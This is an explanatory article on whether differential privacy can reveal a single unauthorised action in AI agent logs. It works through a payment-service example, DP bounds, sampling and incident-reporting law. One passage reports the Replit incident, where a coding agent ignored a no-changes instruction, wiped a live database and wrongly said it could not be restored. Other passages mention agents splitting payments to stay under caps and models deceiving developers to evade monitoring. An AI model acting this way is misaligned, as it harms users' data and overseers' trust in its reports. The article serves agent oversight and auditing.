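# Differential Privacy and the Detection of Rare Violations by AI Agents

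## AI agent logs and how differential privacy protects them

An AI agent is software that acts through tools, such as by sending payments or editing files, with little step-by-step human supervision. The software around it keeps a log, a record of the agent's actions that includes times, inputs, tool calls and results. When an agent does something it should not, the log is often the only way to find out. But the log also contains a lot of confidential information about the people and firms the agent works for, so those who want to check on the agent often cannot read it directly.

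Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one entry in a dataset can change the statistics published about that dataset. The idea dates from 2006. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since used it, and NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a relatively mature technology. DP seems well suited to overseeing agents without reading their logs.

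### What an agent log contains

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of how developers record, organise and analyse these logs. Part of a log has a structure fixed by the logging software, including the identifiers, the types of step and the record of which step called which. The rest is mostly free text, such as the user's questions, the documents the agent retrieved and the messages the language model wrote. Logging systems commonly keep the inputs and results of each operation, but fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. Missing permissions make rule-breaking harder to detect, because a log can show a transfer's amount, time and recipient but not whether anybody had authorised it.

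Published guidance recommends fuller logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the authorisation behind each call and the instruction that led to it. It also warns that such a complete log is a high-value target for attackers.

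In October 2026, while testing a logging system called Soei, Khan and K S (2026) searched real agent logs for strings that look like passwords, access tokens or private keys. The logs covered every coding-agent session they could find on one developer's workstation, 45 sessions and 102,233 records in all. They found such strings in 1,326 records from 16 sessions. The developer had typed only 44 of those records. The agent's own messages made up 654 and arguments it passed to tools made up 628, so the agent had been repeating secrets as it worked. Five distinct tokens account for the 208 matches that Khan and K S rate as high-confidence. Logs from one workstation are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere, but secrets spread in similar ways in other agent systems. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, traces sensitive data through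 database queries, retrieved rows, tool arguments, stored memory and messages between agents. Filtering an agent's final answer does not remove sensitive data from any of these places.

Blacking out the sensitive parts of a log before sharing it works badly. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 240 executions of synthetic data-processing workflows and exported the records under 15 different policies. An attacker then tried to pick out the customer concerned from a list of 32 candidates. Redaction by pattern, which removes anything shaped like an e-mail address, phone number or key, still let the attacker identify the right customer in 225 of the 240 cases, because encoded copies of the identifiers survived in other fields. Some policies, such as consistent pseudonyms that change with each execution, stopped this attack completely. But an exact number can identify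 someone even without a name. An attacker who already knew how many rows each customer owned could match that number to the exact row count in the export, which identified 97 of the 240 customers under every one of the 15 policies. Removing the counts stopped this second attack.

### A payment service with one bad transfer

Suppose a payment service runs AI agents for 10,000 small firms. In one month the agents take 1,000,000 actions, about 100 for each firm. They pay invoices, issue refunds and move money between accounts. Exactly one of these actions is a transfer that nobody authorised.

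An outside auditor wants to know about that transfer. The firms do not want the auditor to see their suppliers, prices and customers, and the service does not want to hand over a log that contains credentials. So the auditor can only put questions about the log to a curator, a trusted party or machine that sees the raw log and releases only the permitted outputs.

Exact answers to questions about large groups can still reveal one firm's data. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes one way this can happen, called a differencing attack. An auditor could ask how many refunds the agents issued this month, and then how many they issued for firms other than Firm X. Each question covers nearly the whole log, but subtracting the second exact answer from the first gives the number of refunds issued for Firm X. The curator can't reliably prevent this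 by refusing suspicious questions, because a refusal can itself reveal information, and identifying dangerous combinations of questions can be computationally infeasible. With differential privacy, the curator instead answers with a controlled amount of randomness in the answer.

### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of their 2006 paper, give the standard definition. It starts from neighbouring datasets, which are two datasets that differ only in the data of one protected unit. For the payment service, let the unit be a single action, so that two neighbouring logs are identical except that one of them contains one extra action. (Protecting a whole firm is a stronger demand, and the choice affects what an auditor can detect.)

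Call the curator's randomised procedure M. It is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M, and the definition assumes nothing about how the data arose. The inequality must also hold with x and x′ swapped, so one action can neither raise nor lower the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, about 2.72 at ε = 1, and about 148 at ε = 5, which gives little protection.

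A procedure with no randomness satisfies the definition only if it gives the same output for every dataset, which rules out exact answers. The guarantee also holds whatever an observer already knows. Someone who has obtained the other 999,999 records still sees nearly the same distribution of answers whether or not the last record is in the log.

DP allows people to learn about a population, but blocks learning that depends on one member's own record. Dwork and Roth use the example of a smoker whose insurer may raise the premium after reading a study showing that smoking causes cancer. The study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data, so on the DP view it leaked nothing about the smoker.

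A looser version of the definition adds a second parameter, δ. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure and shows why it must be tiny. Suppose a curator publishes one randomly chosen record in full half the time, and nothing otherwise. For the payment log, this satisfies the definition with δ = 0.0000005 if neighbouring logs differ in the contents of a single record, yet nobody would call it private. A sensible δ must therefore be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. When δ = 0, the looser definition is the same as the original.

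### Adding noise to a count

How much randomness does an answer need? That depends on the sensitivity of the question, which is the most that one protected unit can change the true answer. For a function f,

S(f) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all neighbouring x and x′.

Adding or removing one action changes a count of refunds by at most 1, so the count has sensitivity 1. A breakdown of the log by type of action also has sensitivity 1, however many types there are, because each action has only one type. Sums of money can have much higher sensitivity. If the service caps transfers at $50,000, one action can change the total by up to $50,000, so the total needs proportionally more noise.

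The Laplace mechanism, which Dwork and colleagues introduced along with the definition, adds a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale λ = S(f)/ε. This distribution is a sharp peak at zero with tails that fall off exponentially on both sides:

density at y = (1/2λ) · exp(−|y|/λ).

Suppose the true refund count is 40,000 in one log and 39,999 in its neighbour, and the curator answers t. The density of t is proportional to exp(−ε|t − 40,000|) under the first log and exp(−ε|t − 39,999|) under the second. The distances in the exponents differ by at most 1, so the densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition of differential privacy requires.

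DP works well for the refund count. Of the million actions, 40,000 were refunds, and the curator releases the count at ε = 1. The noise has scale 1 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.4, so the released number is typically off by one or two. The chance of an error larger than t is e^(−t), which is about 5% for t = 3 and less than 1% for t = 5. An auditor who sees 40,001 instead of 40,000 loses no useful information. Even at ε = 0.1, where the noise is ten times larger, 95% of answers fall within 30 of the truth, an error of less than 0.1%.

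This works because the noise depends on ε and the sensitivity, not on the size of the log. The expected error is the same for a count of 1, 40,000 or 4,000,000.

### Repeated questions and later computation

An auditor could ask for the refund count 100 times and average the answers. If the curator adds fresh noise each time, the standard deviation falls from 1.4 for a single answer to about 0.14 for the average, and rounding the average to the nearest whole number almost always recovers the exact count. Under the composition rule of differential privacy, when a curator answers several questions with parameters ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the answers taken together are differentially private with ε equal to the sum. A hundred answers at ε = 1 therefore have a combined ε of 100, which is too large to protect anyone.

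Curators therefore work with a privacy budget. Dwork and colleagues describe a curator that fixes a total ε in advance and stops answering when the next question would exceed it. If the payment service allows a total of ε = 1 for the month and the auditor has 20 questions, an equal split gives each question ε = 0.05, and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 28. The refund count easily remains useful with that much noise, but smaller counts may not.

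A further property, post-processing, means that no computation on a differentially private output can weaken its guarantee, as long as the computation does not go back to the raw data. The auditor can round the numbers, plot them, combine them with public records or feed them to a more powerful AI system without any further loss of privacy. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses both properties in a Google system that summarises what people use chatbots for. The system's total ε is the sum of the ε used in three steps: grouping the conversations, estimating the size of each group and counting keywords. A language model then writes the summaries from the keywords alone, so that step adds nothing to the total. Post-processing also limits the auditor. If a release reveals almost nothing about a particular action, further analysis of that release cannot reveal more.

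### Who adds the noise

Everything so far assumes the central model, in which a curator holds the raw log. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* points out that DP protects only the outputs in this model, so anyone who breaks into the curator's server sees everything. In the local model, each participant adds noise to its own data before sending it, so the collector never holds the true records.

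The local model is less accurate. Its classic method is randomised response, which social scientists have used since the 1960s for surveys on embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Suppose the payment agents report only whether each action was a refund, and at ε = 1 give the wrong answer with probability 1/(e + 1), or about 27%. From a million actions the collector receives roughly 287,000 reports of a refund, of which some 258,000 are false. Because the collector knows the error rate, it can still estimate the true count of 40,000, but with a standard deviation of about 960 instead of 1.4. NIST gives the example of Apple, which has used the local model to estimate the popularity of emojis and gets useful results only for the most popular ones, which are far more common than an event that happens once in a million actions.

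The payment service runs the agents and already holds the log, so the central model exposes nothing new to it. The auditor must trust that whoever acts as curator ran the computation honestly and on the real log, because DP ensures neither. Still, DP is most likely to be useful here under the central model. If a single bad transfer cannot be detected even with a trusted curator, adding noise locally will not make it detectable.

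### The argument from the single event

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists differential privacy among the ways to balance a complete audit log against the duty to keep as little data as possible. This advice is clearly good for the refund count but not for the unauthorised transfer, because there the whole answer depends on one record.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) defines accountability as the ability to determine whether an agent complied with its rules and to assign responsibility, and argues that no agent system can have it unless someone can reconstruct the agent's behaviour from trustworthy evidence. For the payment service, this means establishing that a certain transfer took place, which agent sent it and what permission it had. Set beside the definition of DP, that requirement leads to a short argument that the two aims conflict:

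1. Holding an agent to account requires knowledge of the individual event.
2. Differential privacy bounds the influence of any individual record on the output.
3. Therefore a differentially private output cannot deliver accountability.

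## When accountability depends on a single event

The argument's first premise is that holding an agent to account requires knowledge of the individual event. Whether that is true depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Four questions about the payment service's log sound alike but need very different answers:

- How often do the agents break the rules?
- Did they break any rule this month?
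- Which record is the violation?
- Who is answerable for it?

### What each question needs

An auditor who wants to know how often violations happen needs only a statistic. Suppose the agents took 20,000 of the month's 1,000,000 actions without a required approval, a rate of 2%. If one of those 20,000 actions were missing from the log, the rate would still round to 2.000%, and nobody would act differently.

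To identify the violation, the auditor needs the record itself or something that points to it, such as a transaction number. Even with an exact count of one violation, any of a million records could be the one. The service can't recall a payment or repay a firm if it knows only the count.

Deciding who is answerable requires that record and several others connected to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a chain of authority that runs from a human user, through the company that deploys the agent, to a main agent, its sub-agents and the tool that acts. In the payment service, a bookkeeper might tell the main agent to pay the week's invoices. The main agent hands a sub-agent an invoice with altered bank details, and the sub-agent pays the wrong account. The fault might lie with the bookkeeper who approved the payment, with the service that let agents pay new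 accounts unchecked, or with whoever altered the invoice. A signature on each step helps, but it proves only that someone's key delegated the authority, not that a human intended this payment. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work because many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

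Whether any violation happened is a yes-or-no question whose answer identifies nobody, but it can be hard to answer accurately under differential privacy. If the log contains 20,000 violations, the answer is still yes after any single record is deleted. But when there is exactly one violation, deleting its record changes the correct answer to no. The logs with and without that record are neighbouring datasets, so a differentially private procedure must give nearly the same distribution of answers on both. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of violations, which the auditor doesn't know in advance.

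Some violations also consist of several records. *Authorization Architectures* discusses agents that combine a series of permitted lookups into something their task never called for, and finds no mechanism that limits this based on the original task. Checking each call individually misses the violation, so only a later audit can catch it. The same is true when an agent splits a large payment to stay under the $50,000 cap. The auditor then needs, say, five specific records instead of one, and an aggregate rate would not supply them.

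### One command, one lost database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported that he had told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

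A violation rate would have been useless to Lemkin, who already knew from the missing data that something had gone wrong. He needed to know what the agent had run, whether his instructions had forbidden it, and whether he could undo it. The agent was wrong about whether he could undo it, which is a good reason to want a log that the agent does not write. One deletion was also enough to show that the agent could reach a live database it should never have been able to touch, which complicates the usual assumption that systemic faults show up in statistics.

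A bad transfer is harder to notice than an empty database. A $900 payment to the wrong account may look like every other payment until a supplier complains, so somebody has to find it first.

### Why reading a sample does not find it

Instead of searching the whole log, the auditor could save effort by carefully reading a random 1% of the records, or 10,000 in all. This sample would have a 1% chance of including the one bad transfer.

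More generally, if the auditor reads a fraction f of the log and it contains k violations, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^k.

At f = 0.01 this comes to about 10% for 10 violations, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Sampling therefore works well for catching an agent that misbehaves hundreds of times a month, but poorly for one that does so once. To have a 95% chance of finding a violation that occurs only once, the auditor must read 95% of the log. Repeating the audit improves the odds slowly. If one bad transfer occurs every month, a year of 1% samples has about an 11% chance of catching at least one of the twelve.

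What does a clean sample establish? If the true violation rate is p, the probability that n sampled records are all compliant is about (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean records it gives an upper bound of 0.03%, or about 300 violations in a log of a million actions. An auditor who reports "no violations found" after such a sample has shown that violations are uncommon, but the log could still contain none, one or 250. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every violation. If the reader misses half of them, the chance of finding the bad transfer falls to 0.5% and the upper bound doubles to about 600.

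Random sampling does not offer much privacy either. With about 100 actions per firm, a 1% sample would show the auditor at least one raw, confidential record from roughly 6,300 of the 10,000 firms, but would have only a 1% chance of including the transfer.

Auditors usually look first at large amounts, new recipients and payments at odd hours rather than picking records at random. This can work far better than chance when the violation is also an anomaly. But finding those records requires scanning the entire log, so this is a form of detection. It also misses an unauthorised payment of an ordinary amount to a familiar supplier.

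### What the law asks for

Most legal duties that apply to agent logs concern single events. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logging. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how the system worked, spot risks and monitor its operation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out related duties. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the system's provider and the organisation using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. A competent authority that makes a reasoned request gets access to the provider's actual logs, with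 no noise added, and must keep their contents confidential.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed these logging duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. Annex III does not list making payments, so the duties would probably not apply to the payment service's agents unless they were also used for something on the list.

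Incident reporting follows a separate timetable. *Article 73*, also from artificialintelligenceact.eu, has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little or nothing to apply to yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those start in December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, California's SB 53, reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is already in force. New York's RAISE Act, whose reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws apply to developers of frontier models, which SB 53 defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

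| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for one incident | 15 days after the provider or user becomes aware | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has grounds to believe, that it occurred |
| Shorter deadline | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
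| Yearly report of totals | None in this article | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

All three regimes require details about the specific event. Under the two state laws, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. Under the EU rules, the provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities.

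The thresholds are high, though. The EU definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. SB 53 covers, among other things, harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. One stray payment falls far below that threshold. But SB 53 also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An incident of this kind doesn't require anyone to be hurt, and a few lines of a log could record all of it.

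For an ordinary bad transfer, payment law matters more. In the United States, Regulation E requires a bank to investigate a consumer's report of an unauthorised electronic transfer, normally within 10 business days, or up to 45 if it provisionally credits the account. In the EU, when a customer denies having authorised a payment, the second Payment Services Directive requires the payment provider to prove that it authenticated the transaction and recorded it accurately. The provider's record that someone used the customer's payment credentials is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation, which is awkward for agents because they routinely hold valid credentials. Regulation E protects only consumers, and the EU rule lets business customers contract out of this protection, so the 10,000 firms might have to rely on their contracts in a dispute, which would still concern one specific transfer.

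Some legal duties do concern rates. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act's post-market monitoring, in which providers review experience from a system's use, can also draw heavily on statistics. In California and New York, yearly state reports must contain "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. Neither state's law specifies differential privacy for these reports, but DP is designed for this kind of publication. The totals depend on earlier, exact reports of individual incidents, which both states exempt from public-records requests.

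### When a rate is enough

The premise looks much weaker if the auditor is concerned about a systemic fault. Suppose the payment service installs a new model, and the number of payments its agents make without checking a supplier's changed bank details rises from 2,000 a month to 20,000. The noise under the 20-question budget has a standard deviation of only about 28, so the auditor would see the jump at once. The jump would be a strong reason to make the service withdraw the new model, and the auditor would not need to see any individual payment. Tracing one bad payment in full might have been less useful, because a single case is easy to dismiss as a slip.

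The company that runs the agents can also be held accountable. A regulator assessing whether the service's controls are adequate may care more about a high rate of unchecked payments than about any single payment that went wrong. The premise that accountability depends on a single event is therefore too broad. It holds when someone must answer for a particular harm, but often not when they must answer for the general quality of an agent or its controls.

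People who recommend DP for agents can reasonably cite such uses. In *The case for differential privacy in the age of agentic AI*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the lawyers Noemie Weinbaum and Roy Kamp ask who controls personal data when an AI system decides how to process it, how to ensure accountability when decisions emerge from autonomous planning, and how to preserve privacy rights. They call differential privacy one of the strongest answers available. It is a strong answer to the privacy question, but nothing in its definition identifies a data controller or determines who made a decision, so accountability needs some other mechanism.

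*Authorization Architectures* recommends applying DP to audit logs themselves, along with encrypting selected fields, limiting access to stated purposes and controlling how long records are kept. It says this combination needs further specification where investigators must reconstruct events across organisations. It also requires audit records that can be traced to a human and are sufficient to reconstruct an incident. A noisy total can't meet these requirements, so the recommendation makes sense only if DP governs some releases from the log while authorised investigators can still access exact records.

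Lahjouji and Colaco's survey recommends DP for releases that aggregate over many records, such as business statistics and published research data. Its comparison of privacy mechanisms rates DP as helping against people who infer hidden facts from published results, but not as addressing policy and consent violations, in which data goes to the wrong recipient or serves the wrong purpose. This category is narrower than violations in general, but the unauthorised transfer is similar because whether it was wrong depends on one act and its permissions. The survey assigns detection, forensics and proof of compliance to a separate mechanism, auditing, which records what data the agent accessed, where it sent the data and under which policy.

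## Why a differentially private answer cannot reveal a single violation

The argument's second premise, that differential privacy bounds how much any one record can affect the output, is true by definition. The auditor needs to know how tight the bound is and whether a clever choice of question, noise or analysis can get around it.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues explain in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) that an unwelcome inference about someone is a privacy breach only if that person's own record caused it. No other record in the log reveals the unauthorised transfer, so anything the auditor learns about it must come from the transfer's own record. Differential privacy restricts this kind of learning. Dwork and Roth state that a curator cannot safely give accurate answers to questions about specific individuals.

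### The two errors of an alarm

Suppose the auditor raises an alarm whenever the curator's output falls in some set S, for example whenever a noisy count of violations is above one half. Let x be the log with the bad transfer and x′ the same log without it. The true-alarm rate T and the false-alarm rate F are

T = Pr[M(x) ∈ S] and F = Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Because the two logs are neighbours, the definition of DP gives

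T ≤ e^ε · F + δ.

The definition also covers the outputs outside S, which raise no alarm. Applying it to them with the logs swapped gives

1 − F ≤ e^ε · (1 − T) + δ.

When ε is small, an alarm that rarely goes off by mistake will therefore usually miss the transfer, and an alarm that rarely misses the transfer will usually go off even when there isn't one. Suppose the auditor wants a 90% chance of catching the transfer at ε = 1 and δ = 0. Then 1 − F can be at most 2.718 × 0.1, or about 0.27, so the false-alarm rate F must be at least 73%. Such an alarm would go off in roughly nine of every twelve clean months.

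Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that the two inequalities, taken over all neighbouring datasets and all sets S, are equivalent to the definition of DP. An alarm that violates either inequality therefore shows that the system is less private than its stated ε. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) uses this to test software that generates artificial networks from confidential ones. Similarly, if a vendor offers an alarm that catches a single bad transfer 90% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate, the system's ε is at least ln(0.90/0.01), about 4.5, even if the vendor advertises a lower figure.

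### What an alarm does to the odds

By Bayes' rule, an alarm changes the odds that the violation occurred as follows:

odds after the alarm = (T/F) × odds before it.

When δ = 0, T/F is at most e^ε, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by at most e^ε. An auditor who thinks there is a 1% chance of a bad transfer has odds of 1 to 99, and at ε = 1 an alarm can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. An auditor who starts at 50% can reach at most 73%. The absence of an alarm can lower the odds by at most the same factor, which would leave the second auditor at about 27% or higher.

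At ε = 1, an auditor who initially puts the probability of a violation below about 27% can never reach 50%, whatever the curator releases. Such an auditor will be right most often by ignoring the release and always concluding that there was no violation.

Privacy specialists use the same arithmetic to limit what attackers can learn. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) propose that the data holder decide how far a release may shift an attacker's odds, then calculate ε from that limit. In one of their examples, the holder tolerates at most a doubling. For the transfer alarm, that limit means an ε of at most ln 2, about 0.69, and the auditor's 1% estimate can rise only to about 2%. The definition of differential privacy doesn't distinguish between attackers and auditors, so the same limit applies to what either can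 learn from a record.

The calculation assumes that the two logs differ in only one record. Pathiraja and Reiter similarly assume that an attacker's beliefs about everybody else's data don't depend on that one record, and they note that this can fail when records are related. An agent with a stolen credential might send 300 bad transfers instead of one. The logs with and without the theft would then differ in 300 records, and an alarm could shift the odds that a theft occurred much further.

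### The smallest possible error

Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, reduce the problem to a single number. Let f be any yes-or-no question about a dataset, and let x and y be neighbouring datasets for which the correct answers differ. Their Claim 1 is that every ε-differentially private procedure for answering f is wrong with probability at least

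1/(1 + e^ε)

on x or on y.

Suppose the correct answer is yes on x and no on y, and that the procedure wrongly outputs yes on y with probability below 1/(1 + e^ε). Differential privacy then keeps its probability of outputting yes on x below e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so it wrongly outputs no on x with probability above 1 − e^ε/(1 + e^ε) = 1/(1 + e^ε). The two error probabilities therefore cannot both be below 1/(1 + e^ε).

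The claim concerns the larger of the two errors, since a procedure that always outputs "no violation" is always right on the clean log and always wrong on the other. Asif and colleagues wrote about anomalies, but their proof assumes nothing about f except that one record decides the answer, so it also applies to violations.

| ε | Most that an alarm can multiply the odds | Lower bound on the larger error | Lowest false-alarm rate for a 90% chance of catching the transfer |
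|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.475 | 89% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.269 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.0067 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.000045 | 0.004% |

At ε = 0.1, the best possible alarm is barely more accurate than a coin toss, which has an error of 0.5. Asif and colleagues conclude that DP inherently cannot identify anomalies accurately while keeping data private. This conclusion is fair for the top two rows. In the bottom two rows the alarm is accurate, but it is disputed whether such a release is still private.

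### One transfer against none

Suppose the auditor asks the payment service's curator how many violations the month's log contains. The true answer is one, or zero if the bad transfer never happened. The curator adds Laplace noise with scale 1, which gives ε = 1, and the auditor raises an alarm if the result is above one half.

On the clean log, the auditor raises a false alarm when the noise exceeds one half, which has probability ½ · e^(−1/2), or about 30%. On the log with the transfer, the auditor misses it when the noise is below minus one half, which is equally likely. The same noise barely affected the refund count of 40,000, but here the quantity of interest is smaller than a typical error.

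Laplace noise falls slightly short of the theoretical limit. Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, study a version that produces only whole numbers, called geometric noise:

Pr[Z = z] = (1 − α)/(1 + α) · α^|z|, where α = e^(−ε).

At ε = 1, the noise is zero 46% of the time, and +1 or −1 about 17% of the time each. The chance that it is +1 or more is α/(1 + α) = 1/(1 + e^ε), or 26.9%. The alarm is therefore wrong 26.9% of the time on each log, which is exactly the limit in Claim 1. Over a year with no violations, the auditor would expect about three false alarms.

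Ghosh and colleagues proved that, for a single count, geometric noise is at least as good as any other procedure with the same ε, whatever the user believed beforehand and however heavily they weigh different errors. The proof assumes only that users never prefer a larger error to a smaller one and that they interpret the output sensibly.

### Finding one record in a million

Even a correct alarm would leave the auditor with a million records to search. The curator could instead label every action as compliant or not, adding noise to each label separately. Every action keeps its place in the list, so neighbouring logs here differ in what one action was. At ε = 1, each label is wrong 26.9% of the time, so about 269,000 of the 999,999 compliant actions are falsely flagged as violations. The real violation is flagged 73% of the time. A flagged action then has about a 1 in 368,000 chance of being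 the violation, compared with 1 in a million before. This is an increase by a factor of e, the maximum under the odds bound.

The curator can shorten the list, but only by making it less likely to contain the transfer. A 1% false-flag rate means 10,000 false flags and, at ε = 1, at most a 2.7% chance of flagging the transfer. Reading 10,000 actions at random would find it 1% of the time, so the private list is at most 2.7 times as likely to contain the transfer as a random list of the same length.

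Publishing a single transaction number, the curator's best guess, is harder still. On a clean log, the probabilities of naming each of the million actions add up to at most 1, so they average at most one in a million. Turning one of the actions into a violation can multiply its own probability by at most e^ε. The average chance of naming the right record is therefore at most

e^ε / 1,000,000.

The chance of naming the right record is about 0.0003% at ε = 1 and 0.015% at ε = 5. It is still only 2.2% at ε = 10, where a yes-or-no alarm is almost never wrong. Naming the right record 90% of the time requires an ε of at least 13.7.

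*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) gives a similar example with randomised response. Reporting the truth 75% of the time corresponds to ε = ln 3, about 1.1, when respondents choose between two answers, but to an ε of about 9.3 when they choose among 3,790 emojis.

### Raising ε

In *Is differential privacy the right fit for your problem?*, privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines suggests asking whether a small change in the data could lead to a completely different decision. If so, the analyst should look for a more robust question, such as one about age ranges instead of exact ages, or use something other than DP. Desfontaines lists the search for outlying individuals among the poor fits for DP. A more robust question about the payment service would be about violation rates, but the answer would not help the firm that lost the money. An auditor who insists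 on the original question has to relax something else, and the privacy parameter ε is the natural place to start.

At ε = 5 the alarm works well, with both errors at about 0.7%, but an attacker's test works equally well. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) gives the theoretical maximum for an attacker's success rate at guessing whether somebody's record is in the data. The maximum is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and above 99% once ε exceeds 7. These figures equal one minus the error in Claim 1.

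Many organisations accept an ε of this size anyway. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability* adopts three tiers proposed by Google researchers, in which an ε up to 1 gives strong guarantees, up to 10 is a practical compromise, and above 10 leaves people highly vulnerable. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024) kept its total ε to 10 or less. It concedes that a factor of e^10 is a very weak guarantee against the worst possible attacker, but cites evidence that it still protects well against realistic attackers, who have limited access to the data and the mechanism. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), which reports an ε of 18.19 in production, questions whether any ε other than zero has a clear privacy interpretation. It also warns that organisations may use the label "differential privacy" to imply protection they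 do not provide. Cyffers replies that privacy risk is hard to estimate under any method, so this is no reason to prefer an alternative to DP.

For a yes-or-no alarm, a large ε might catch the transfer and still protect the firms in practice. Kifer and colleagues imagine an exact count of 52-year-old women in a survey, which is 523 with one woman's record and 522 without it. How much 523 reveals about her depends on what the observer already knows. Likewise, a competitor who sees a refund count close to 40,000 learns little about one refund unless it knows about nearly all the others. The auditor can detect a lone violation much more easily, because the count of violations would otherwise be zero. At ε = 5, the service could therefore publish a violation count that exposes a lone violation and a refund count that tells most outsiders almost nothing about any one refund.

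That protection depends on the competitor's ignorance, though, and the main attraction of DP is a guarantee that holds whatever an observer already knows. An insider who knew about the other refunds could use the release to determine whether the last one took place. Even this compromise fails for naming the transfer, because the required ε of 13.7 lies beyond all but the most vulnerable tier. *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2014) shows how little protection remains at that level. In its example, a procedure publishes a person's record with probability 0.99 if the person is in the database and one in a million if not. The ratio of those probabilities is 990,000, which requires an ε of about 13.8. Naming the transfer 99% of the time requires about the same ε because it involves a similar ratio.

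### Raising δ

The δ term allows an alarm that sometimes detects the transfer and never raises a false alarm, which is impossible with ε alone. Setting F = 0 in the first inequality gives T ≤ δ. A curator could publish an exact flag with probability δ and nothing otherwise, and an auditor who received the flag would be certain that the transfer had happened. The odds bound does not hold in this case, which is why it requires δ = 0.

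But a 90% chance of catching the transfer this way requires δ = 0.9, and the definition would then let the curator publish any firm's records in full nine times out of ten. A sensible δ for this log is far below one in a million, which adds less than a one-in-a-million chance of detection. Combining the two parameters hardly helps. With both, the larger error is at least

(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε),

so cutting it to 5% at ε = 1 takes a δ of about 0.81. Kifer and colleagues warn that people often misinterpret δ. A buyer who compares only the ε of two products could easily overlook a value like this.

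### Asking again

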